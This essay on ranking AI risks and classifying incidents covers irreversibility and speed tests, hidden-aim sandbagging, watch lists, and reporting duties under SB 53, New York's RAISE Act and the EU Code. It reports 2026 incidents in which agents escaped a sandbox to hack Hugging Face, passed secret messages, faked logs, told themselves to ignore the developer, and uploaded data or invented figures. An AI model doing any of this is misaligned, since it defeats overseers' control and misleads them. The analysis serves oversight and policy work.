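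A seizure of power can happen quickly. Chin uses the 1973 coup in Chile as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover, but the coup resembles a human seizure of power at least as closely. President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44% six months earlier, yet he could do little when the military turned against him. The coup ended 46 years of democratic rule, and the dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years.

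Coup leaders normally need thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group could take power without that cooperation and would have less reason to fear a mutiny later. Chin also says AI-enabled surveillance and control could help authoritarian regimes. A government that can identify every opponent early may be much harder to remove than Chile's was.

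However, Chile returned to democracy, so a coup alone does not establish a permanent loss. Even a harsh government that lasted for decades would not meet the survival test if people could eventually replace it. People also disagree about which concentrations of power are dangerous, and an AI company has no special authority to settle that for a country.

The company may also have a conflict of interest. If its executives could use its most capable model to gain power, they are poor judges of how highly to rank that risk. Outsiders should help rate it and have access to the evidence behind the rating.

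### Mass manipulation and the removal of persuasion

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and did not add it to the Research Categories. The company said that many of the challenges require systemic or societal solutions. It also said that the framework covers risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead rely on its Model Spec (published guidelines for how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

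The need for a societal response doesn't distinguish persuasion from the risks OpenAI still tracks, because OpenAI also recommends contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness when a model has Critical biological capabilities.

Its argument about severity is stronger. OpenAI measures severe harm in deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A campaign that changed the result of an election might cause none of these directly, so it would count only if it led to something that did, such as a war. This is a consistent reading of the definition, but it gives no weight to the loss of a fair election in itself.

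*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected responses to the change from researchers. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that makes tools to fight AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, said it ignored the danger to children and to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried that companies might lower the priority of risks just as their systems came close to posing them.

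An anonymous AI safety researcher defended the change. He thought it reasonable for OpenAI to address malicious persuasion through its terms of service, because such persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than the risk of a chemical attack. Persuasion can also be beneficial. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

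In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the critique most relevant to irreversibility. He accepts that a company has good reason to exclude a harm that people can deal with after it starts. But he argues that manipulation could persuade the people who would have to correct it not to act. In the extreme case, a model could convince its testers that it wasn't dangerously persuasive.

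This argument is good for extreme persuasion but weaker for ordinary propaganda, which leaves many people unconvinced and free to respond. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a large Chinese effort to silence critics, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI could still learn about it from one user's account and investigate.

The same case shows a limit of monitoring after release, because the operation also used locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones, which OpenAI can't observe. Chinese law enforcement appears to have gone ahead with one campaign, against a prime minister, without using OpenAI's model.

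OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework, but it calls its approach "exploratory" and sets capability levels only for the framework's other three categories. Google DeepMind's framework also covers harmful manipulation, according to Stelling and colleagues, so a developer can include the risk without waiting for perfect tests.

OpenAI also updated its Model Spec in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that human agency is now one of its five core values, and that models should help users make their own decisions. The company acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the new version. A guideline for good behaviour also can't show how persuasive a model would be if someone misused it.

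Most manipulation can reasonably stay below the highest tier. It should move up if there is evidence that a model can stop people from recognising or correcting the harm, because the main argument for treating the harm as repairable would no longer apply.

### A model that hides dangerous aims

A model might acquire an aim its developer didn't intend and behave well whenever it is likely that someone is testing it. The speed test can't be applied until someone detects the problem, because the response margin is measured from detection. A planner who assumes a long lead time because none can be measured would rank the risk too low.

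OpenAI divides this problem between two Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards. It says that some of these capabilities pose no direct risk but could weaken the safeguards against other risks. This is a reason to rank them high. If a model can hide its knowledge of biology, a low score on a biology test is no longer good evidence that it is safe. Sandbagging should therefore rank at least as high as the worst capability it could conceal.

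A clean test result may be very weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and uses a test that never flags a harmless model. If the test catches 90% of models with such an aim, a pass lowers the estimate to about 0.2%. If a model with such an aim can recognise the test and pass it 95% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 1.9%.

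Nobody can prove that a model has no hidden aims, so if suspicion alone were enough for the highest tier, every capable model would be in it permanently. Chin adds that arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically present catastrophe as the default outcome without describing the physical steps that would lead to it.

A planner can avoid this problem by ranking models on what they could do if they had a dangerous aim. A model that can change its developer's monitoring software has many more ways to cause a disaster than one that only drafts letters for a person to check. OpenAI lists several arguments a company could use to show that a misaligned model is safe. Two of them, that the model can't act autonomously and that it lacks the access to cause harm, don't require anyone to know its aims.

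The planner can also estimate a lead time in advance, starting from the first harmful action that a monitor could detect. If a model could delete its logs and copy its weights five minutes after that action, and staff need an hour to stop it, the margin is minus 55 minutes. The company would then have to restrict the model's access before having any reason to suspect the model.

Those restrictions matter more as models improve. At the highest of the three loss of control levels in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a model is so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control. OpenAI says it has already treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. The same caution makes sense here, provided the company also considers what the model can reach.

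### Why "instantaneous or irremediable" admits slow harms

OpenAI's last criterion requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, so a harm that takes thirty years and can't be repaired passes. A company that leaves such a risk off its list must be relying on another criterion. OpenAI doesn't track gradual disempowerment or concentration of power, and it doesn't explain in its framework which criterion either one fails.

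Gradual disempowerment is most likely to fail the "measurable" criterion, because it results from the combined effects of many AI systems and the institutions that use them, and a test of one model's capabilities can't measure most of that. A company would also have to track changes in society, such as how many important decisions people still make themselves. Few companies commit to monitoring conditions outside their own models. Ten of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 10% or less on monitoring changes in external risk levels.

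A company could also argue that these harms are not "net new", since coups, propaganda and automation predate modern AI. Whether this argument works depends on how specifically the company describes the outcome. A small group seizing power is an old risk, but a small group seizing power without an army's support may be a new one. OpenAI's definition favours the more specific description because it includes the scale, cost and kind of actor involved. An influence operation with hundreds of staff was possible with existing tools, but the same operation run by one person would be net new.

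The criterion for severe harm could also exclude gradual disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence over civilisation. This might cause no deaths or economic damage, in which case it would not reach OpenAI's threshold. The threshold doesn't measure loss of self-government, so failing to reach it would be a poor reason to exclude this risk.

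Persuasion differs from these cases because OpenAI could argue that persuasion's effects are neither immediate nor irremediable. Mowshowitz found no other technical ground for excluding it. He objects that the harm may become irremediable, in which case OpenAI would need another ground.

### Whether hard-to-measure risks should lose priority

Measurable thresholds are easier to act on, and they make it harder for a company to claim that it has met a vague commitment. Cohere, another AI developer, excludes several risks, including autonomy and self-replication, on similar grounds. Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere sees limited methodological maturity and transparency in the studies of these risks' likelihood.

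A lack of measurements makes an estimate less certain, but not necessarily lower. Suppose one disaster has a 1% chance of happening, based on good evidence. The evidence for a second, equally severe disaster is poor, and a planner thinks its chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3.9%. The average is 2%, so the second disaster deserves more concern.

The planner may have little basis for the 3.9% in this calculation, and someone who wanted a risk in the highest tier could choose a larger number. Planners should therefore require some evidence for each step of the pathway, as they would for a threat to survival, but the evidence doesn't have to be a test score.

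A strict measurability rule also gives AI companies an incentive not to develop tests for inconvenient risks. A company decides how much to spend on developing tests, so it can keep a risk off its list by never paying for a test of it. Companies also have some discretion over which risks they list. For example, the 2023 version of OpenAI's framework had High and Critical thresholds for persuasion, and the 2025 version has none.

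Mowshowitz argues that needing more research to quantify a risk doesn't remove the risk. He would have OpenAI track such risks with a qualitative assessment and treat a model as High if it might be High. This would produce more false alarms and delay some safe models. A company could limit both by giving itself a deadline, such as one year, to develop a test. If it missed the deadline, the qualitative rating would take effect. OpenAI sets no such deadline for its Research Categories and promises only periodic reviews.

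### Separate tiers for urgent and grave risks

An organisation can create separate top tiers for urgent risks and grave risks so that the two don't compete. The urgent tier would contain live incidents in which a fast response could prevent serious harm. The grave tier would contain standing risks that could cause permanent or existential losses, including those that develop over decades. The cyber outage would go in the urgent tier, gradual disempowerment would go in the grave tier, and a model caught hiding a dangerous aim could go in both.

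The main benefit of giving slow-moving risks their own team is protected funding. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes governments that repeatedly divert attention to emergency relief when an industry visibly collapses, while people's role in the economy slowly erodes. A company can make the same mistake if one team handles both urgent incidents and slow-moving risks, because some incident nearly always seems more pressing than a thirty-year problem.

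The main drawback of protecting staff is that they are unavailable for emergencies. Suppose a company has 20 safety engineers and reserves five of them for grave risks. If the work divides evenly, an emergency that all 20 could contain in three hours will take the other 15 four hours. The extra hour could turn a positive margin negative. But letting the urgent team borrow the five whenever it wants would remove most of the protection.

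Two tiers also require two sets of rules, reviews and senior decision-makers. Executives could use the grave tier to acknowledge risks without acting on them. Each risk in that tier therefore needs a named owner, a budget and tasks with deadlines, which make the tier harder to ignore but also more expensive to run.

### A watch list for slow harms

A company can instead keep slow harms on a watch list and raise their tier when a measurement crosses a set level. Stelling and colleagues look for a similar "if-then" structure in safety frameworks, where a company must show that its protections meet a matching standard if a risk indicator reaches its threshold. The table gives invented examples for four risks.

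| Risk | Measurement | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of influence | Share of critical tasks that staff can still do without AI | Below 80% | Retrain staff before automating anything else |
| Concentration of power | Number of people who must approve a change to the most capable model's instructions | Fewer than three | Ask outsiders to review access |
| Mass manipulation | How many people the model persuades in a trial, compared with a skilled human writer | Twice as many | Restrict political uses and warn election officials |
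| Hidden aims | How much the model's behaviour changes when it has signs that a test is under way | Any large change that nobody can explain | Remove access to sensitive systems |

A watch list takes less work than a second tier because most risks on it need only regular measurements. It also gives outsiders something specific to check. But it works only if the trigger comes early enough. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, one research priority Kulveit and colleagues list is to find the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Until researchers find them, a company might set its trigger beyond one.

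The choice of baseline can also hide a slow decline. If staff lose 3% of their remaining skills every year, a trigger set at a 5% annual fall will never go off, even though after 20 years they will have about 54% of the skills they started with. A slow harm therefore needs a trigger measured from a fixed starting point.

More cautious triggers bring more false alarms. A company that checks 20 measurements four times a year, with a 2% chance of a false alarm on each check, should expect one or two false alarms a year. That is manageable if a trigger starts an investigation, but expensive if it automatically halts development.

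### A rule for breaking ties

A tie-breaking rule determines what happens when two top-tier cases need the same people. It is the easiest remedy, since a company can write one in an afternoon, but it adds no staff and makes no difference to a risk that was never placed in the tier.

When urgency and severity favor different cases, staff should prioritize the one where delay would do more harm. A hospital outage should come before a study of gradual disempowerment if a day's delay could lead to deaths in the hospital but would barely affect the study. Ranking cases by urgency alone would neglect slow risks, while ranking them by severity alone could leave hospitals offline for work that could have waited.

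This rule has a weakness, because delaying work on a slow risk by one more day nearly always seems harmless. A manager could reasonably decide each day to postpone the study, and after a year it would still not have begun. The rule therefore needs a limit, such as ten days' postponement in any quarter. After that, the company would have to find other staff for the next emergency or ask its board for an exception. The limit will occasionally slow the response to a real emergency, so the board should decide in advance how much delay it will accept.

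## How the AI incidents of 2026 were classified

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which their AI agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. That figure comes from TechRadar, whose contributor puts the real number at over 80. About half of the incidents reached somebody outside the company. Companies and officials had to decide which incidents were serious enough to report, and they sometimes rated the same event very differently.

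### Which incidents developers must report

California, New York and the EU each define a class of AI incidents that developers must report. Defining this class, like defining a P0 tier, requires deciding which events are serious enough to separate from the rest. However, the class determines whom a company must tell rather than what it must do first.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

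- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception does not count if it occurs in a test that aims to provoke it.

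Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

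A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule resembles the speed test, but it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds of incident require harm to have happened already. Suppose a developer loses control of a model that is about to interfere with a hospital's equipment but has not yet hurt anyone. Under the law's wording, the 24-hour deadline applies only if the model has also deceived its developer in the way the fourth provision describes. SB 53 would not require the developer to warn the hospital, though any sensible developer would.

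New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, shows that the Act's provision on deceptive models is almost identical to California's. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same, but New York gives developers much less time to report other critical safety incidents than California does. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes a limit of 72 hours, which starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

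The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines that include five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

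| Rules | When the clock starts | Usual deadline | Shorter deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or reasonably believes so | 72 hours | 24 hours, on the same condition |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer becomes aware of the incident | 15 days for serious harm | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

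The two states shorten the deadline when people are in imminent danger, while the EU Code bases it on the kind of harm. SB 53 does not mention irreversibility or human survival. The EU's definition of a serious incident refers to irreversibility only for disruption of critical infrastructure.

When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a developer notices strange log entries on 1 March, has good reason to suspect an incident on 3 March, and confirms it on 10 March. New York's deadline would be 6 March, four days before the confirmation. California's would fall between 16 and 25 March, depending on which of these events counts as discovering the incident. SB 53 does not define discovery.

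### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get a better score.

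METR, a non-profit that investigated the intrusion, found that agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI says the agents accessed limited private data. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company has called the intrusion its most severe model-driven activity of this kind to date. In its first statement, quoted by Common Dreams, OpenAI described "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities".

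California's emergency office disagreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, said at a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from a think tank on AI governance.

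### Why the verdicts differed

The intrusion scores differently on each of the three tests. It partly passes the irreversibility test. Nobody can undo the agents' access to private data, but Hugging Face contained the intrusion within five days and the amount of data was limited.

The attack meets the speed criterion, at least from OpenAI's perspective, because the agents had carried out much of it days before the company's employees found any traces.

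The intrusion fails the survival test because breaking into a platform for sharing AI models does not threaten humanity. But agents that escape, coordinate and falsify their logs are evidence about loss of control, so the intrusion is a reason to give that standing risk a higher priority.

The intrusion therefore belonged in the highest tier while it was under way, when nobody knew how far the agents would go. It could have moved down once responders had stopped the agents and established what they had reached. OpenAI used "unprecedented" to describe what the intrusion revealed about its models, whereas California's officials had to decide whether it met a legal definition that depends mostly on injuries, deaths and very large losses. Nobody has reported any of these.

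The provision on deception is the only part of SB 53 that might have covered the intrusion. Faking activity logs looks like an attempt to get around monitoring. The provision's exclusion covers only tests that aim to provoke deception against the developer. OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not clearly apply. But the deception would also have had to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and reasonable people could disagree about whether an attack on Hugging Face does.

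The EU Code has a class for serious cybersecurity breaches, so an intrusion that injures nobody fits its rules more easily. OpenAI notified the EU, but this doesn't establish that the intrusion met the legal definition, because a company may report an event without being sure it has to.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the intrusion, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and broken the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The lawsuit does not contradict the emergency office, because a company can endanger the public without causing a critical safety incident as SB 53 defines it.

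State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener has an interest in defending his own bill, but OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has also called for a stronger SB 53 since the attack.

A wider definition would not necessarily have made this intrusion public sooner. OpenAI published its preliminary findings on 21 July, two or three days after its employees found the traces. SB 53 would have allowed it 15 days to report to the state, which does not have to publish the report.

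### Activity on a German wiki

OpenAI publicly disclosed another incident only after outsiders found it. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered roughly 17,000 posts by its agents on DSEwiki, a dormant site for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They published their report on 4 September 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

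OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to CNA. The Next Web considers OpenAI's distinction between this activity and the Hugging Face intrusion real, because the intrusion had security consequences for another organisation, while the wiki activity looked to OpenAI like a research finding.

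The wiki activity fails all three tests because the posts can be deleted, did not threaten sudden harm, and did not endanger human survival. OpenAI could reasonably have given the incident a low severity rating, but a low rating doesn't justify keeping an incident secret. The agents breached safety controls in the spring by writing to an outside website, before other agents broke into Hugging Face. Their activity was useful evidence that OpenAI could not reliably contain its agents.

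The effect of earlier disclosure is less clear. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders learned of the wiki activity weeks before September, while they were handling the aftermath of the Hugging Face intrusion. If that is right, disclosing it then could not have prevented the July attack, but it could have prompted other developers to check whether their own agents were doing the same thing.

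OpenAI also filed a serious incident report about the wiki with the European Commission, which confirmed the filing on 7 September. Hennis argues that the activity did not obviously meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account identified a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. It is hard to see how posts on an abandoned wiki could amount to serious property damage.

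The same company therefore decided that an event did not need public disclosure but reported it as a serious incident. Companies have good reason to report doubtful cases to the EU, because under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. A "serious incident" report is therefore weak evidence that the incident was severe.

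The Commission did not say when the report arrived or which provision OpenAI filed it under, so outsiders can't check whether the company met a deadline. The Next Web also qualifies OpenAI's claim that it had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, since the company had signed the Code, whose safety chapter had applied since August 2025.

### The Medicare portal

In another incident, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia. OpenAI told the agency 84 days later.

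That figure does not show how long OpenAI knew about the breach before notifying Australia. If the company discovered it on day 80, it gave notice within four days, and the delay would mainly be a failure of detection. If it discovered the breach on day 10, it waited 74 days, which would mainly be a failure of notification.

The reporting deadlines in California and the EU don't guarantee that the victim hears about an incident. SB 53 normally requires a report to California's emergency office, and the AI Act requires one to the AI Office. A developer could meet both deadlines without telling an affected Australian agency, unless another law, such as one on data breaches, required it to.

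The breach does not pass the survival test, and whether it passes the irreversibility test depends on what was in the files. Nobody can make medical records private again once someone has copied them, but copying an unpublished table of national totals might do no harm. Someone has to find out what the files contained before lowering the incident's priority. Services Australia was best placed to do that because it knew what it kept on the portal, which is a reason to tell the victim before the developer finishes its own investigation.

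### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for deciding which cases of misalignment to disclose. The company uses "misalignment" to mean behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*.

Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They place it on one of three tracks:

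| Track | When OpenAI aims to publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | No fixed deadline |

These tracks sort incidents by how soon OpenAI can publish an account, not by how dangerous they are. OpenAI said the Hugging Face intrusion would have been on the third track, which is for complex cases involving other organisations. The company's most severe incident of this kind would therefore have had no publication deadline, while an incident in which a model uploaded one picture to a public website might have had a deadline of six business days.

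There are good reasons to delay publishing some serious cases. If an agent has exploited a flaw that nobody has fixed, an early account could help criminals exploit it too. The victim may also need time to secure its systems. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security and legal obligations can delay the details.

OpenAI should not use these tracks to decide what to work on first, because a case that is ready for disclosure could still involve an agent that engineers have not stopped, even though it needs little further investigation. OpenAI's governance framework mentions a separate response plan for rating severity, so the company can record both a track and a severity rating for each case. It could also set a deadline for the initial notice on the third track, even if the full report has none. Six business days would usually be enough to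 say that an incident has occurred and that the company has told the victim.

OpenAI released six reports along with the framework, the earliest about an incident in October 2025. Fried and Sabin describe what the models did:

- An unreleased model added instructions to its own summaries telling itself to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- Models tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol.
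- A model searched public code for leaked access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones.
- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services without asking the user.
- Models in supposedly separate training exercises used an internal software store as a message board.
- Agents shared a workbook through public hosting services although their instructions allowed only local files.

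The uploads are the hardest of these to reverse, because anyone could have copied the files before somebody removed them. Whether that matters depends on what the files contained. The instructions to ignore the developer are easier to reverse, since an engineer can delete the summary containing them, but they are more worrying as evidence. They come closest to the behaviour in SB 53's provision on deception, though the law also requires a sign of materially increased catastrophic risk.

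OpenAI warns against using the reports to measure how often its models misbehave. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which cases to publish. CNA notes that the company did not present these cases as covering the full range of severity. An employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership but, according to accounts of the framework, not to anyone outside the company.

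### Control incidents and near misses

Under the practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026, a control incident involves significant uninstructed actions that breach an operator's explicit or implicit limits. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. According to The National Law Review, an action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

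If an agent sent out private files on its own initiative, the agencies would treat this as primarily a control incident. They would not classify it that way if the agent was obeying instructions that a criminal had hidden on a web page, because the agent would be doing what somebody told it to do.

This distinction helps engineers find the cause and choose a fix, since the first case requires protection against attackers and the second may require changes to the model's training. It should not affect the initial priority, because the victim loses the same files either way. TechRadar's contributor objects to the exclusion for a similar reason, and points out that the guidance mainly addresses developers although the victims are often other organisations.

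*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that resembles a control incident but did little harm. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

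The table applies the definition and SB 53 to four incidents. The agencies have not ruled on these cases, so the third column is an interpretation of their wording.

| Incident | Known effect | Control incident | Reportable under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents accessed limited private data | Yes | No, according to state officials |
| German wiki | About 17,000 posts on a dormant site | Yes, if the posts count as significant | No, according to Mission Local |
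| Medicare portal | An agent accessed non-public files | Yes | Probably not, without injury or enormous losses |
| Visa forms | 20 incomplete applications, none of them processed | Yes, if the submissions count as significant | Probably not, for the same reason |

The federal definition puts an attack by hundreds of agents in the same class as 20 unfinished forms. The definition helps an engineer decide when to open a file, because the engineer can recognise an uninstructed action before anyone knows how much harm it has done. It does not help the engineer decide which file to work on first, and the practices recommend severity scoring without supplying a scale.

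Companies can use the three tests to rank cases within this broad class. The Hugging Face intrusion would come first while the agents were active. The Medicare breach would come next until somebody knew what the agent had copied. The wiki and the visa forms could wait until morning if engineers had stopped the agents and found no other agents doing the same thing.

Some of the practices apply after the emergency ends. Before restarting agents, an operator should check that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agents did. If the incident happened during training, the operator should avoid recovery methods that reinforce the unwanted behaviour or make it harder to detect. For example, penalising a model only when a monitor catches it cheating might teach the model to hide its cheating better.

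The practices also call for notifying any party whose systems an agent compromised, even if that party was not the final target. This would cover the gap in the Medicare case. Operators should also share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. But the guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify a number of days. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has been stricter. Hoefer reports that it told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, and that it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

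### GovAI's case for wider reporting

GovAI argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. The public learned of the recent incidents through outside researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements. Several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements, so GovAI sees this as a sign of important gaps.

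Its first recommendation is to make developers report near misses. Hennis notes that the EU Code already requires signatories to reassess their safety frameworks if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. But the Code requires them to report only serious incidents, so regulators may not hear about a near miss that leads a company to change its framework.

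GovAI also wants the rules to cover incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would change less in California than it seems, because developers must already state under SB 53 whether an incident involved internal use. The main obstacle to covering such incidents there is that most of the law's categories require injury, death or catastrophic harm, wherever the model was running.

The case for independent investigation is stronger. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, examined the Hugging Face intrusion because OpenAI let them. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. They could therefore explain what the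 agents did, but not determine whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

Several of GovAI's other recommendations would make such investigations easier. It calls for rules on which data developers must preserve and more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action. Both could have helped Hugging Face find out whose agents were attacking it. GovAI also recommends that developers write plans for fixing failures, with follow-up checks and a way to share the lessons.

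Companies may be reluctant to provide this information because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but it also lets the attorney general share them with other parts of government. A company being sued by the attorney general therefore has reason to be less candid. GovAI recommends testing safe harbour arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for early and honest reports. These arrangements would still have to allow penalties for negligence, or a company could avoid responsibility by reporting its failures promptly.

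A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would remove the harm requirement for most categories. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, lists unauthorised access to weights, deception against the developer and loss of control as triggers that require no damage. Developers would have 72 hours to report. According to the commentary, this requirement would cover every model that breaks out of its test environment, and nobody can make a networked environment completely secure.

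That reading would probably have made the Hugging Face intrusion reportable, along with many smaller escapes. The number of reports might still be manageable. If developers had reported all of the roughly 80 incidents that TechRadar counted from July to October, regulators would have received about 20 a month. Near misses could add many more, so a regulator would need its own way to decide which reports to read first.

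### The view that the incidents did little harm

Most of the known incidents did little damage. About half never reached anyone outside the developer, and others ended in a spam folder or on an abandoned website. Rare incidents also attract far more attention than the many runs in which agents behave as they should. Few of the known incidents belong in the highest tier if judged by harm alone, and California had a sensible reason not to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity problem.

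Some experts also object to how people describe these incidents. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control" after the Hugging Face intrusion. She argued that they confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function, which determines what a model gets credit for in training. OpenAI had given the models a hacking task and the tools to attempt it. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents.

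Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called the same intrusion "a quintessential warning shot" about catastrophic risk. He and Khlaaf disagree about what the event shows, but an incident with a mundane cause can still be important. Bonta also rejects the image of rogue AI and blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety, yet he considers the attack serious enough for a lawsuit.

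The federal definition of a control incident avoids part of this dispute because it does not depend on whether a model has its own motives. OpenAI told its agents to do well on a hacking benchmark but did not tell them to attack Hugging Face. The attack was therefore uninstructed, even if a badly designed reward fully explains it.

The cause still affects what a planner should do. If ordinary security failures caused most of the incidents, developers can prevent many of them soon with tighter network limits and better monitoring. But if the models' growing ability to get around controls also contributed, those measures may stop working as the models improve. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that both were factors, and that OpenAI had lacked sufficient controls while its models had advanced faster than it expected.

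Who or what limited the damage also matters. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was involved. The wiki had hardly any users to disturb. In the visa case, the applications were incomplete and the State Department processed none of them. Anthropic's controls did not stop the model from submitting the forms, so the lack of damage is poor evidence that those controls would stop a model that could complete them.

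## Classifying before the facts are known

California's officials had weeks to decide whether the Hugging Face intrusion met a legal definition, but someone responding to an alert may have only minutes. The responder often doesn't know whether the damage is permanent, how much lead time remains or what the agent can reach. The harm may happen while the responder waits for those facts, but if every unexplained alert goes into the highest tier, the team will have no time for the serious ones.

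### When to escalate

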